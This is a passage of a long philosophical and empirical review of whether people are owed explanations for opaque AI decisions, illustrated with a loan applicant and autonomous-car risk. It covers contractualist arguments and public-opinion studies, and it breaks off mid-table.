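Explanations might prevent harm, for example by helping people catch a system's mistakes. Many defenders of procedure-based evaluation also hold that decision-makers can owe people an explanation even when it would not change the result.

Suppose Ana, who runs a small cleaning business, asks a bank for $15,000 to buy a van. She earns $40,000 a year and has debts of $22,000. The bank's opaque system gives her a 14 per cent chance of failing to repay, and the bank refuses everyone above 10 per cent. The prediction is accurate, because 14 of every 100 applicants like Ana would fail to repay, so an explanation would not get her this loan. But she wants to know what makes her a high risk, and nobody at the bank can tell her.

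### Informed self-advocacy

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) argues in four steps that the bank owes Ana an answer:

1. People have a weighty and widespread interest in informed self-advocacy.
2. Opaque decision-making threatens that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

Informed self-advocacy is the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution. Vredenburgh divides it into representation, agency and accountability. Ana would represent her interests by commenting on the bank's lending policy, exercise agency by paying off debts to qualify next year, and hold the bank accountable by making it correct a mistake.

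This interest is important in institutions that are hierarchical and that people can't realistically avoid. People at the top of a hierarchy make rules for everyone else, who often don't know what the rules are. Private companies can count as unavoidable if they provide something people need for a fair chance in life. Ana could go to another bank, but she would find it hard to build a business without credit.

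Vredenburgh illustrates the threat with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without ever telling him the charge. Even if K. were guilty and knowing the charge could not have saved him, his punishment would be illegitimate, because people must have a chance to avoid punishment by following the rules, and K. did not know the rules. In a real case, Washington, D.C., introduced a complex, secret model in 2009 to identify poor teachers. Teachers the city fired could find nobody to explain why.

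Vredenburgh concludes that people need to know why a decision-maker considers a factor relevant, in addition to having evidence of unfairness. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm's father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a discrimination complaint, but most people would not have known what to make of the score.

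She therefore thinks the bank owes Ana a statement of the rule it applied and the main reasons for that rule, such as "we refuse people whose debts exceed half their income, because they often fail to repay". It also owes her an account of what people generally have to do to satisfy the rule. Ana must be able to demand both, since a bank that could choose whether to explain would keep too much control.

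An experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School gives another reason not to leave this to lenders. Chan had people act as loan officers and use an AI's predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. They avoided examining the system's rationale if it made them morally uncomfortable (*When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges*, 2026).

### Is the cost tolerable?

The fourth step raises a dilemma, because a simple explanation may be too vague to help Ana, while a detailed one may be too expensive for the bank to produce and too hard for her to understand. Vredenburgh answers that a general description of the rules is usually enough, as long as people can get free help from experts, as they do from caseworkers in a welfare office.

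Her example is an Australian algorithm for detecting overpaid benefits, which spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. A fruit picker who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners had published this method, people could challenge their supposed debts without learning more about how the government had handled their own case.

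For opaque systems, Vredenburgh suggests building a simpler program with explicit rules and checking that its outputs match the original system's. The bank could then use the simpler rules to explain decisions without giving up any accuracy. But these explanations are post hoc, so the rules may match most decisions and still give the wrong cause.

Vredenburgh accepts that some systems may be too complex to describe both simply and accurately, and her answer in those cases depends on what the system distributes. If it distributes benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough. If the stakes are high and it distributes harms or entitlements (things people have a claim to), the right to explanation forbids opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to follow the rules. The law can treat credit, for example, as an entitlement. On this view, the bank may have to replace its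 system with an interpretable model and accept some loss of accuracy.

For loans, the extra errors of an interpretable model could well be tolerable. If it wrongly refused 20 more of every 1,000 creditworthy applicants than an opaque model did, those people could still find out why and try again.

A right to explanation is much harder to defend when it would lead to more deaths. Vredenburgh borrows her test from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that a policy's burdens are tolerable if the policy can be justified to each person, so that nobody could reasonably reject it. In a city of a million people, system E would expose the average resident to a 60-in-a-million risk of death each year, and system S to a 40-in-a-million risk. A resident could reasonably ask why they should face a 50% higher risk so that someone could explain the crash if it killed them. Vredenburgh mostly discusses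 the burdens of producing and using explanations, and she accepts that banning complex systems everywhere would be too great a burden. Her argument therefore supports a right to explanation where it costs money or causes inconvenience, but it gives the council little reason to choose E.

Her stricter rule for harms makes most sense for harms like punishment, which people can avoid by obeying the law. It fits road deaths less well, even though they are plainly serious harms, because pedestrians can't protect themselves from a faulty car simply by learning the rules it follows.

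### Power over people

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) starts from power, meaning one-way control, rather than from the needs of one applicant. The bank can change Ana's prospects and options, but she can't change the bank's. AI can also concentrate power in fewer hands. The head of the company that makes COMPAS, a tool that predicts rearrest, could influence bail decisions in dozens of places by telling its engineers to adopt a different idea of fairness. Before such software, nobody could do that without going through legislatures and courts.

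Lazar thinks power can do good, such as protecting the weak. But even when people use it for good ends, it is in tension with three democratic values: freedom from wrongful interference, people treating one another as equals, and a community's control over its own affairs. Good results are therefore not enough, and the right people must also hold the power and exercise it through legitimate procedures.

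Suppose every bank in the country bought its lending system from one company, and the system was accurate and treated all groups fairly. Someone judging the system by its outcomes would find little to criticise. Lazar could still object that one company was deciding who could borrow, and that the public could not tell whether it had the authority to do so or was using that authority properly. He holds that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to judge both when power amounts to governing, which means setting and enforcing the norms by which an institution works.

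This explanation differs from the one Vredenburgh's argument gives Ana, because it is owed to the whole community and need not say why the bank refused her in particular. According to the summary in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), it must cover the decision rules, whether the training data is suitable evidence, how robust the process is, and whether the system can make the right decisions for the right reasons.

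The argument is stronger for a system that most lenders use than for one small bank with many competitors, because such a bank hardly governs anyone. It also counts less against opaque systems than it first appears to, because a company could still publish who authorised its system, what data it learned from and how it performed in tests. The company could not show that the system decides for the right reasons, and the public would have to judge how much that matters.

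### Planning a life

The philosopher Bram Vaassen, in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022), bases the case for explanation on personal autonomy, people's ability to shape their lives according to their own goals and preferences. Knowing what caused a result helps people change it. Opaque systems that make life-changing decisions can deprive people of this knowledge, even if the decisions are accurate and fair.

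Ana could spend a year paying off $6,000, find a regular client to make her income steadier, or give up on the van and look for a job. Each choice has drawbacks, and she can't sensibly compare them without knowing which would change the bank's answer. If she guessed and got the loan next year, she would have succeeded by luck, without being in control of her plans. On this argument, the bank is obliged to tell her what caused the refusal, especially the causes she can do something about.

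The bank may be able to provide some of this without understanding its system. It could run Ana's application again with debts of $16,000 and see whether the answer changed. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, accept that letting people try different inputs has some limited benefits. But they point out that the line between acceptance and refusal moves whenever developers update the system with new data. Ana could spend a year reaching a target that no longer applied. This can happen with an interpretable model too, although she could at least see what had changed.

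### A substitute for the real reason

Babic and Cohen spend most of their article criticizing post-hoc explanations. They argue that these are supposed to give people the actual reasons for a decision but provide only a story that fits it. Their example is a fictional law school that chooses students by test scores and college grades. On data about 150 students, a simple formula that separates acceptances from rejections with a straight line makes nine mistakes, while a neural network that uses a curve makes six.

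If the school uses the network, it can explain a rejection by fitting a straight line to part of the curve. The line almost matches the curve for average applicants. But an applicant with a very high test score of 175 would conclude from the line that a grade average of about 3.0 was enough, when the network requires at least 3.4. Similarly, a post-hoc explanation might indicate that Ana would qualify for a loan with debts of $20,000. If she paid off $2,000 to reach that figure and applied again, she would be refused again, because the bank's system would accept her only at $16,000.

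LIME tries to avoid this by fitting a new line for each person. It looks for the simple model that minimises:

mismatch with the opaque system near this person's case + complexity of the simple model

The designers of the explanation method have to choose how to measure mismatch, what counts as "near" and how heavily to penalise complexity, and mathematics alone does not settle these choices. Two applicants can also receive explanations that contradict each other. In the law school example, a line that correctly explains one student's rejection would admit another student whom the network also rejected. If the two students compared explanations, they would see that the school had not applied either rule to everyone.

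Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design", though they don't mean that the software intends to deceive. They compare the software to a clerk who has to tell a prisoner why a judge refused parole. The clerk notices that everyone who got parole that morning had earned a school diploma in prison, and gives the lack of a diploma as the reason. The clerk doesn't know whether the judge cared about diplomas. If everyone released had worn a blue T-shirt, that pattern would have fitted the judge's decisions just as well.

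The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that a bank refusing a loan can give any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low income, even if it does not know what led its system to refuse. Philosophers would call this a normative reason, which justifies a decision, rather than a motivating reason, which is what led to it.

Babic and Cohen reply that normative reasons can hide discrimination. A judge might give Black defendants longer sentences out of racism but always say they showed no remorse. That may be a legitimate ground in every case, but the judge never applies it to white defendants. Babic and Cohen accept that courts often have to settle for the reasons a judge states, because people can't always know their own motives. An interpretable model doesn't have this limitation, so they think it should be the default unless there is evidence that an opaque one is more suitable.

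This also explains how Ana could have reason to complain about a correct refusal. Babic and Cohen describe a doctor who orders unnecessary tests to make money and happens to find a rare tumour. The patient benefits, but people can still blame the doctor. Similarly, even if Ana's debts made her a bad risk, the bank's system might have refused her because of her neighbourhood, which it used as a stand-in for ethnicity. She would then have reason to resent the bank for using such a system, but she can't find out whether that is why it refused her.

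### A justification instead of an explanation

Babic and Cohen have since put more weight on normative reasons. *Justifiability and AI* (2026), which they wrote with the philosopher Julian Savulescu, argues that what matters to people is a right to justification, not to explanation. The three still favour interpretable models where developers can build them, but for images, text and other complex data the real reasons for a decision may be inaccessible.

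Justifying a decision can work like an appeal. An appeal judge usually asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons support the decision, not what went on in the trial judge's mind. If a system places a patient low in the queue for a kidney, the hospital could compare the patient's need and chances of survival with those of others, and check that race played no part. People, not software, would have to do this moral reasoning.

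On this view, the bank owes Ana an honest argument that refusing her was acceptable. It could say that her debts are high, that lending to people with such debts often leaves them worse off, and that its refusals don't fall unfairly on any group. But it must not pretend that the system decided for these reasons. Babic and colleagues think that giving such an argument can be a way of respecting people even if it does not improve the decision, limit anyone's power or help the person get a different result. They also warn against using justifications merely to keep people quiet.

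The proposal avoids the dishonesty of a false explanation, but the imaginary racist judge is still a problem for it, because that judge could also justify each sentence. Babic and colleagues can answer that a justification must cover the pattern of outcomes as well as the single case. That requirement would eventually expose the judge, but it would not expose a bad reason that affected only Ana. She also would not learn from a justification how to qualify next year, which Babic and colleagues treated in their earlier article as one of the main purposes of an explanation.

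### The case against a right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no such right. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific decision, a right to a general explanation of a whole system, and a right based on public reason, the idea that power needs a justification citizens can accept. They argue that each is unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure what matters.

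Ana's case illustrates all three problems. She wouldn't need an explanation if she only had to correct a mistake in her file. It may be impossible to find out what actually caused the system's output. And if she suspects discrimination, she would learn more from a comparison of thousands of decisions than from an explanation of the one about her.

Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that an individual decision was unjustified. They consider such cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. But while the system remains opaque, nobody can count the cases that only an explanation would reveal. A right can also be worth having when the wrong it protects against is rare. Even if most arrests are lawful, everyone who is arrested should be able to ask a court to check. The objection is more convincing when explanations are very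 burdensome to provide, because a rare benefit may not justify imposing that burden regularly.

Cordasco and Véliz argue in the *Journal of Business Ethics* (2026) that this loss is often unavoidable. An explanation helps people speak up for themselves only if it is reliable, meaning it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning someone else can check it. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria rather than set them in advance.

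If a bank lent to anyone whose debts were less than half their income, Ana could check its decision with a calculator. But if the bank wants to lend to people who will repay, it has to discover what predicts repayment. An experienced loan officer might sense that Ana's business plan is weak without being able to prove it. If the officer had to give her reasons she could check, they might ignore the plan and rely on her debts and income, and so make worse decisions. Cordasco and Véliz hold that a similar trade-off applies to AI systems, and conclude that the interest in self-advocacy can't by itself support a general right to explanation.

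This directly challenges Vredenburgh's fourth step. The strength of the challenge depends on how much accuracy is lost, which varies by task. On tables of data such as loan records, interpretable models have often done nearly as well as opaque ones, although the newest opaque models have widened the gap. The loss may be greater for hiring or for judging a business plan, where much of what matters is hard to write down. Cordasco and Véliz also accept that people are sometimes owed a detailed explanation for other reasons, namely legality, fairness and trust. Ana might therefore still be owed one if the law required it or if there were signs of discrimination.

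The fairness argument is strongest in court, where a fair trial includes being able to answer the case against you. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) connect rights to explanation with the value of contesting a decision, because opaque systems that assist judges can make their rulings harder to challenge. If contesting a decision is valuable in itself, a court has a reason to use an interpretable system even when it is somewhat less accurate. Babic and Cohen accept that trade-off in criminal justice, and say that in some contexts people should give up "a little (or perhaps even a lot) of accuracy".

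They suggest that a more accurate but less explainable system may also be right for allocating organs, where a less accurate one could lead to more deaths. That is harder to accept. Patients have good reason to want both to know why someone else got the kidney and to have the system that keeps the most patients alive.

### What a pedestrian loses

Unlike Ana, a pedestrian hit by a car running system S has not applied for anything and can't submit a better application next year. If the crash was fatal, the victim can no longer plan anything. Vaassen's argument therefore hardly applies, and neither does the part of Vredenburgh's about agency.

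However, people do need to predict what cars will do. Babic and Cohen imagine two navy pilots flying one behind the other. The second pilot has to know why the first slows down, because believing a false reason could lead to a collision the next time. Pedestrians usually need less explanation, since they can learn from experience that cars stop at crossings. But explanations could still be justified by their outcomes. If S recognised people by their bright jackets, knowing this could save a pedestrian in a dark coat.

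The arguments about representation and power apply more to the council's decision than to the crash. Residents can reasonably demand a say in whether S drives on their streets, and an account of who approved it, on what evidence and with what limits. The council can give them all of this without knowing how S recognises a pedestrian. It can also give an injured person the kind of justification Babic and colleagues describe, by explaining why it chose a system it expected to kill fewer people.

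The council can't answer the question of blame. The car may have failed to detect the pedestrian, or it may have detected them and put the passenger's safety first. The pedestrian's family might see the first as a terrible accident and the second as an insult to the person they lost. The company could tell them whether its engineers had programmed the car to favour passengers, but not whether the network had learned to do so from its data.

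## Can a system that harms fewer people still wrong some of them?

The family of a pedestrian who dies under S may have a complaint besides the lack of an explanation. If the council had chosen E, the pedestrian might still be alive. S would cause 40 deaths a year and E would cause 60, but the 40 need not all be among the 60. Suppose that 30 people would die under either system. Then choosing S would save 30 others who would have died under E, but 10 people would die who would have lived under E.

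### Different victims

The philosopher Patrick Lin (2013), in *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars*, considers driverless cars that halve American road deaths, then about 32,000 a year. The cars might save 20,000 people but be involved in 4,000 new deaths. Lin thinks the ratio of people saved to new victims matters. Many people would hesitate to accept cars that saved all 32,000 original victims but killed 31,000 other people, even though 1,000 fewer people would die. But a rule that a system must save two or three people for every new victim would be arbitrary.

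Lin gives a real example in *Tesla Autopilot Crash*. A driver died when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that was crossing the road. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, responded that Autopilot could save about half a million lives a year if every car had it. Lin replied that someone driving without Autopilot would have seen the lorry and braked or swerved, so this driver would have lived.

Lin still defends replacing one set of traffic victims with a smaller set. Most victims of ordinary traffic accidents are victims by chance, and there is no reason why they should die rather than anyone else. Nobody has a right never to be in an accident, so the change need not violate anyone's rights.

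Another reason to accept new victims is that almost any change to traffic creates some. If the council retimed its traffic lights, different people would be at each junction when a driver made a mistake. The same would happen if it replaced E with a slightly better version. A city that refused every change with new victims could never make its roads safer. But Lin's defence works only if the risk falls on people more or less at random.

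### Justifying a risk to each person

Scanlon's test, which Vredenburgh applied to the burdens of explaining decisions, can also show whether the 10 have a real grievance. It comes from contractualism, the theory that a policy is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that permit it. The test compares the strongest complaint any one person has against the policy with the strongest complaint anyone would have against the alternative. It does not allow small complaints to be added together to outweigh a large one. In Scanlon's example, a worker in a television transmitter room is suffering painful electric shocks, and the station can rescue him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. It must do so, however many millions of people are watching.

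The council therefore can't answer the 10 people's complaints just by pointing out that 30 is more than 10. The answer it can give depends on whether it considers the complaints before or after the event.

Before the event, nobody knows who the victims will be, and if all million residents are equally exposed, S lowers everyone's annual risk from 60 to 40 in a million. Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging a policy by each person's risk beforehand. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, sets out one of Frick's main arguments. If a risky policy affected only one person and was in that person's interest, it would be permissible. Adding a second person in the same position creates no conflict, because the policy is in that person's interest too, and the same is true of each further person until the whole city is included. It would be strange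 if S became wrong merely because the city had become large enough for someone to die.

After the event, the victims have lost their lives, however small the risk to them was. A contractualist who judges complaints from this standpoint gives theirs full weight, even though nobody can yet name them. But the 10 whom S would kill still don't have a winning objection to S, because each of the 30 whom E would kill has an equally strong objection to E. The complaints of 10 people on each side balance, which leaves 20 more people with a complaint against E. Scanlon has argued that extra people can break a tie like this.

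The after-the-event view is much more restrictive when the alternative harms people less severely. If the council banned cars, each resident would lose some convenience, but no one's loss would be as bad as a death, so the view seems to require a ban.

Steuwer objects that it also makes the answer depend on who decides. Suppose polluted water will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities add a chemical that gives each person a one-in-40-million chance of dying. California has 40 million people, so there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will die, and the state might have to refuse to add the chemical. In Santa Barbara County, which has about 450,000 people, the chance is about 1 per cent. The county could add the chemical, and so could every other county of that size, although each resident would face the same risk as if the state had added it.

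Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, identifies another consequence of the after-the-event view. Suppose you must either fire a revolver once at a person, with a bullet in one of its six chambers, or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. Either way, the expected loss is one-sixth of a death. Zameska argues that you must destroy the box, because contractualism requires people to justify their acts to actual people. If the box is empty, nobody inside it could have objected to its destruction, and firing the revolver would have put a real person at risk without protecting anyone.

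The same reasoning seems to require destroying the box even if it might contain 100 people, when the expected loss would be about 17 deaths. Zameska accepts that this looks implausible, but attributes it to the general contractualist rule against adding up harms, and allows that critics could use the case against the whole theory. The case does not bear directly on the choice between E and S, because both would kill people who certainly exist. But it does show the danger of objecting to S on behalf of the 10 while ignoring how many people are on the other side.

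*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the before-the-event view can't explain why society owes compensation to the victims of useful but risky practices. If S was a good bet for everyone, the people who died under it seem to have no complaint. Yet most people would think the city owed their families something. Since nobody could tell which 10 of the 40 would have lived under E, the council would have to compensate all 40 families.

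### Unlucky victims and doomed ones

The risk of 40 in a million assumes that S could make a fatal mistake with anyone. Suppose instead that the 10 new victims all come from a group of 100 residents who use an unusual type of walking frame, which S fails to recognise. The annual risk for that group would be at least one in ten.

Steuwer argues that such people can have a strong complaint even if nobody knows who they are. The example is a vaccine that seriously harms a few of the people who take it. If a random mutation causes the harm, everyone really has a small chance of suffering it, and the victims are unlucky. If a genetic predisposition causes it, people with the predisposition are doomed from the start. Doctors would estimate the same small risk for every patient in both cases, but Steuwer thinks the doomed patients have a stronger complaint.

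According to Steuwer, Frick holds that if identifying the eventual victims is impossible or too burdensome, decision-makers should treat everyone as having a small complaint. Steuwer replies that a policy must be justifiable to each person, whether or not anyone can find out who that person is.

This dispute matters more for an opaque system. If engineers could explain S's mistakes, they could say whether the mistakes were random or mostly involved people who moved in a certain way. Without that explanation, the council may not know whether the 10 would be luckless or doomed. On Frick's view, that ignorance could make S easier to justify, which seems wrong if more testing could have removed the ignorance.

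Steuwer also tells a story, which may not be true, about an Allied air base in the Second World War whose pilots had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Under another plan, half of the pilots would have flown with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, and the other half would have stayed behind. If the base had drawn lots to decide who flew, each pilot would have gone into the draw with a one-in-two chance of surviving, but the base rejected the plan.

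Frick has a test that can explain why. It requires each step of a policy to be justifiable to everyone when that step is taken, so a fair draw does not excuse sending the losers to certain death. The test would still apply after the council had installed S. If the council learned that S kept hitting people with walking frames, it could no longer justify S by saying that everyone had seemed to benefit at the start.

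### When pedestrians pay for passengers' safety

The council may also know in advance that some people will be worse off. Suppose 900,000 residents mostly travel by car and 100,000 mostly walk, and that S protects its passengers much better than E but hits more pedestrians.

| Group | Deaths under E | Deaths under S | Annual risk under E | Annual risk under S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car users (900,000) | 54 | 28 | 60 in a million | 31 in a million |
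| Walkers (100,000) | 6 | 12 | 60 in a million | 120 in a million |
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 60 in a million | 40 in a million |

Someone who counts only deaths would still choose S. But Frick's argument no longer supports S, because a walker who cared only about their own safety would choose E. S adds 60 in a million to each walker's risk, while E adds 29 in a million to each car user's. A walker's complaint against S is therefore about twice as strong as a car user's complaint against E, and a contractualist who judges before the event could reject S even though it would save 20 lives.

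This result depends on the groups' sizes. If they were equal, any fall in total deaths would mean each car user gained more than each walker lost, and S would pass the same test.

The source of the risk may matter as well as its size. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Lin (2016) suggests that passengers should arguably bear more of the risk, or even all of it, because they bring the machine into public spaces. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan quote Germany's ethics code for automated vehicles in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*. The code describes the main purpose of these systems as improving safety "for all road users". If this means every group of road users, S does not achieve that purpose, even though it reduces harm overall.

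Doubling the walkers' risk would be hard to justify, but rejecting S would mean 20 more deaths a year. The council should first try to share the risk differently, for example by making S drive more slowly where many people walk. The conflict may not arise, since Waymo's cars did not have significantly more crashes of any type, including those with pedestrians, than human drivers.

### A safer system with a wrongful rule

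People can also have a complaint against a system that makes them safer. Suppose that 100,000 residents belong to an ethnic minority, and that S brakes slightly later for them than for other pedestrians. Their annual risk falls from 60 in a million under E to 50 in a million under S, while everyone else's falls to 39 in a million. The city still has 40 deaths a year under S.

The minority's complaint is about how S treats them compared with other people. A shop that gave all its customers a discount, but gave a smaller one to customers of one ethnic group, would wrong those customers even though they paid less than before. Shin (2009), in *The Substantive Principle of Equal Treatment*, describes equal treatment as a moral limit on the reasons people can have for singling others out for worse treatment.

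Lin shows how a rule that reduces harm can still be unfair. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, it would probably do less harm by hitting the one with a helmet. But a car programmed to do this would penalise riders for protecting themselves, and might encourage them to stop wearing helmets. Lin compares such rules to selecting military targets.

In S, however, there may be no such rule. Basl and Behrends explain in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that a car's behaviour in a crash depends on how its designers trained it, even if they never considered that kind of crash. Training a car on unavoidable crashes might make it worse at ordinary driving and so cause more deaths. The car that saves the most lives overall might therefore, in rare cases, swerve into five people instead of one. Its designers could regret that outcome and still have made the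 right choice.

The company could offer a similar defence of the late braking. Perhaps its training videos showed few people from the minority, and nobody intended the result. That would make the company less blameworthy than if an engineer had written the rule on purpose. But the defence works only if the company can't correct the fault without causing more deaths. If it could retrain S to brake equally early for everyone, it could not excuse the delay by saying E was worse. Making S brake later for the majority, however, would help nobody. If nobody can correct the fault, whether the council should refuse S depends on whether any safety gain can outweigh a wrong of this kind.

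### What statistics by group reveal

The council could discover the late braking without understanding S, but probably not by counting deaths. At the majority's rate, the minority would have about 3.9 deaths a year instead of 5, and chance alone would produce 5 or more in about a third of years. The council would need roughly fifteen years of data on deaths to have an even chance of a statistically significant result. Braking times would reveal the difference much sooner, because the cars brake for pedestrians every day. Engineers could also compare how S responds to dummies with different skin colours.

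Some unfairness would not show up in the statistics. If the minority lived on quieter streets, S could brake later for them and still kill them at the same rate as everyone else. The statistics would also not show a fault that affected people with walking frames if nobody recorded who used one.

Statistics can also reveal a difference without showing whether it is unfair. Babic and colleagues imagine a flu outbreak in which the rule is to treat the sickest patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. If the white patients are sicker, the difference need not count against the rule. But if illness is harder to detect in Black patients, some who should be treated first may be refused. The hospital could find out by re-examining patients it had refused, so it would need to explain the pattern but not how any software works.

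The way a hospital reaches a balanced total can still be a problem. In another version of the example, the hospital notices the imbalance and starts treating the poorest patients first. It ends up treating equal numbers from each group, but patients could still object that it changed the rule halfway through.

### Trusting a system without understanding it

These cases come from *Justifiability and AI*, in which Babic, Cohen and Savulescu argue for a right to justification. In their view, people can trust a model they don't understand if it is both reliable and justifiable. A model is justifiable if there is a sufficiently acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms.

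Babic and colleagues make the same point about paracetamol as London made about aspirin, and add that trust in a drug depends partly on the institutions that approve it. Understanding a system isn't enough to make people trust it, either. If a simple, transparent system allocated organs fairly except that it lowered the chances of anyone who drove a red sports car, people would trust it less once they understood it.

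Babic and colleagues test a justification by moral argument. In one example, 50 white patients, all in their fifties and in poor health, come before 50 Black patients, all in their twenties and in good health, in a queue for kidneys. Tom, who is Black, is number 57. Without looking inside the software, Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify his place. But they acknowledge that someone might defend the same queue if coin tosses had produced it. They think a random process could be acceptable for distributing scarce vaccines in an emergency, but would normally be wrong for organs. They do not decide whether a justification should depend on the process, the outcomes or both, because they expect the answer to vary with the context.

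This account works well for complaints about who bears the risk. The council could tell the families of S's victims that it had lowered the risk for everyone. It could not honestly tell the walkers this, so it would have to offer them another argument or change how S drives. The council could respond to either group without explaining how S makes its decisions.

The late braking is harder to judge. If only outcomes count, the council could defend S by saying that the minority is safer than it would be under E, but that wouldn't address their complaint. If the process counts too, the council has to know whether S treats people differently because of their ethnicity, which tests can only partly show. The account therefore partly meets the demand for ethical assessment, but also changes it. It can establish whether the council was right to use S, but not whether S hit a particular person on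 acceptable grounds.

Babic and colleagues would reply that appeal judges don't look for hidden motives either. They note, though, that an appeal court would want to know about any evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe. A hidden ethnic bias in S would be relevant for the same reason. Courts can usually presume that a judge is honest, but a neural network may have learned something objectionable from its data. The council would therefore have to test S for bias before offering anyone a justification, and it could test only for biases that somebody had thought of.

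## How do the public and the law weigh safety against explanation?

The council answers to its residents and to the courts, but neither public opinion nor existing law gives it a simple answer in choosing between S and E. People say they want explanations when asked in general terms in surveys, but many give them up once they see that the system would be less accurate. The law requires reasons for some decisions and evidence of performance for others.

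### When people see what an explanation costs

Two British research bodies have twice asked the public to weigh accuracy against explanation. They told people that AI may decide faster and more accurately than humans, but that its decisions may not always be explainable. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) reports that 10 per cent put accuracy ahead of explanation, 26 per cent wanted an explanation in some circumstances even if that made decisions less accurate, and 22 per cent always wanted one. The largest group, 31 per cent, thought that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), 8 per cent put accuracy first.

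These figures are weaker evidence of public support for explanation than they seem. The question did not specify a decision or how much accuracy people would lose. The answer about humans also let people avoid the choice, because they could pick it without deciding whether they would accept more mistakes in return.

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain for *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. In one study, 261 Americans rated how important it was that AI systems with accuracy from 60 to 90 per cent could be explained. The average rating was at least 3.72 out of 5 at every level of accuracy.

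In two other studies, with 112 and 1,344 Americans, people moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. They did this for five uses, including allocating vaccines, hiring and reviewing insurance claims. On average they favoured accuracy, and they did so more strongly when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, although people in an earlier study had rated explanations as more important under those same conditions.

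The average preference was weak, only about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) from the middle of the slider in both studies, so a large minority of answers probably favoured explanation. High stakes also had a very small effect in the larger study. Nussberger and colleagues add that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive.

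### Two citizens' juries

In a citizens' jury, members of the public hear from experts and discuss a question before they vote on it. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report on two five-day juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. The organisers chose 18 people for each jury to resemble the population of England. One expert argued for putting accuracy first and another for putting explanations first.

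The jurors then considered four decisions and chose among three imaginary systems for each. The ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019), a report by Britain's data protection regulator, gives the accuracy levels they saw. The votes were:

| Decision | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
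| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors favoured accuracy in medicine because it would save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. They also noted that stroke patients rarely ask how doctors made the diagnosis. They thought accuracy mattered less in hiring because there isn't necessarily one best person for a job, and that an explanation could help a rejected applicant do better next time. In the criminal case they worried about biased data, and many doubted that software could judge something as complicated as whether a person would reoffend.

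The kidney vote is the most surprising, because a kidney given to one patient is unavailable to others. Jurors seem to have thought mainly about the patient who receives it. One compared that patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know that they have won but not the order in which the balls were drawn. A patient who is repeatedly passed over has a much stronger reason to ask why, and the vote might have been closer if a witness had spoken for such patients. Jurors did hear from someone waiting for a kidney, whereas in the hiring and criminal cases they heard from people who would use the systems, not people the systems would judge. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have affected the votes.

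The gap in accuracy was also very large. Out of 1,000 stroke patients, the fully explained system would be wrong about 250 and the unexplained one about 50. We therefore can't tell from the votes what jurors would have done if the gap had been 20 patients instead of 200. McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, reads the juries' findings as ambivalent rather than as a clear preference for accuracy in some settings. The kidney case offers some support for this reading, since 13 of the 36 jurors said that an explanation was fairly or very important to the individual, but only 3 voted for a system that gave one.

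Still, the juries help explain why the British surveys found so little support for accuracy. The same people can want explanations from a court and accuracy from a hospital, and a question about AI decisions in general can't show that difference. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should set different rules for different fields instead of giving everyone a right to an explanation in all circumstances.

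### Putting a price on an explanation

To find out how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation, researchers have to vary the two separately. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) did this with 1,919 American job seekers. Each chose eight times between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems' features varied at random, including who made the decision, whether they gave a meaningful explanation, whether applicants could appeal to a human, and what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 per cent).

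| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that a job seeker chose it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 percentage points |
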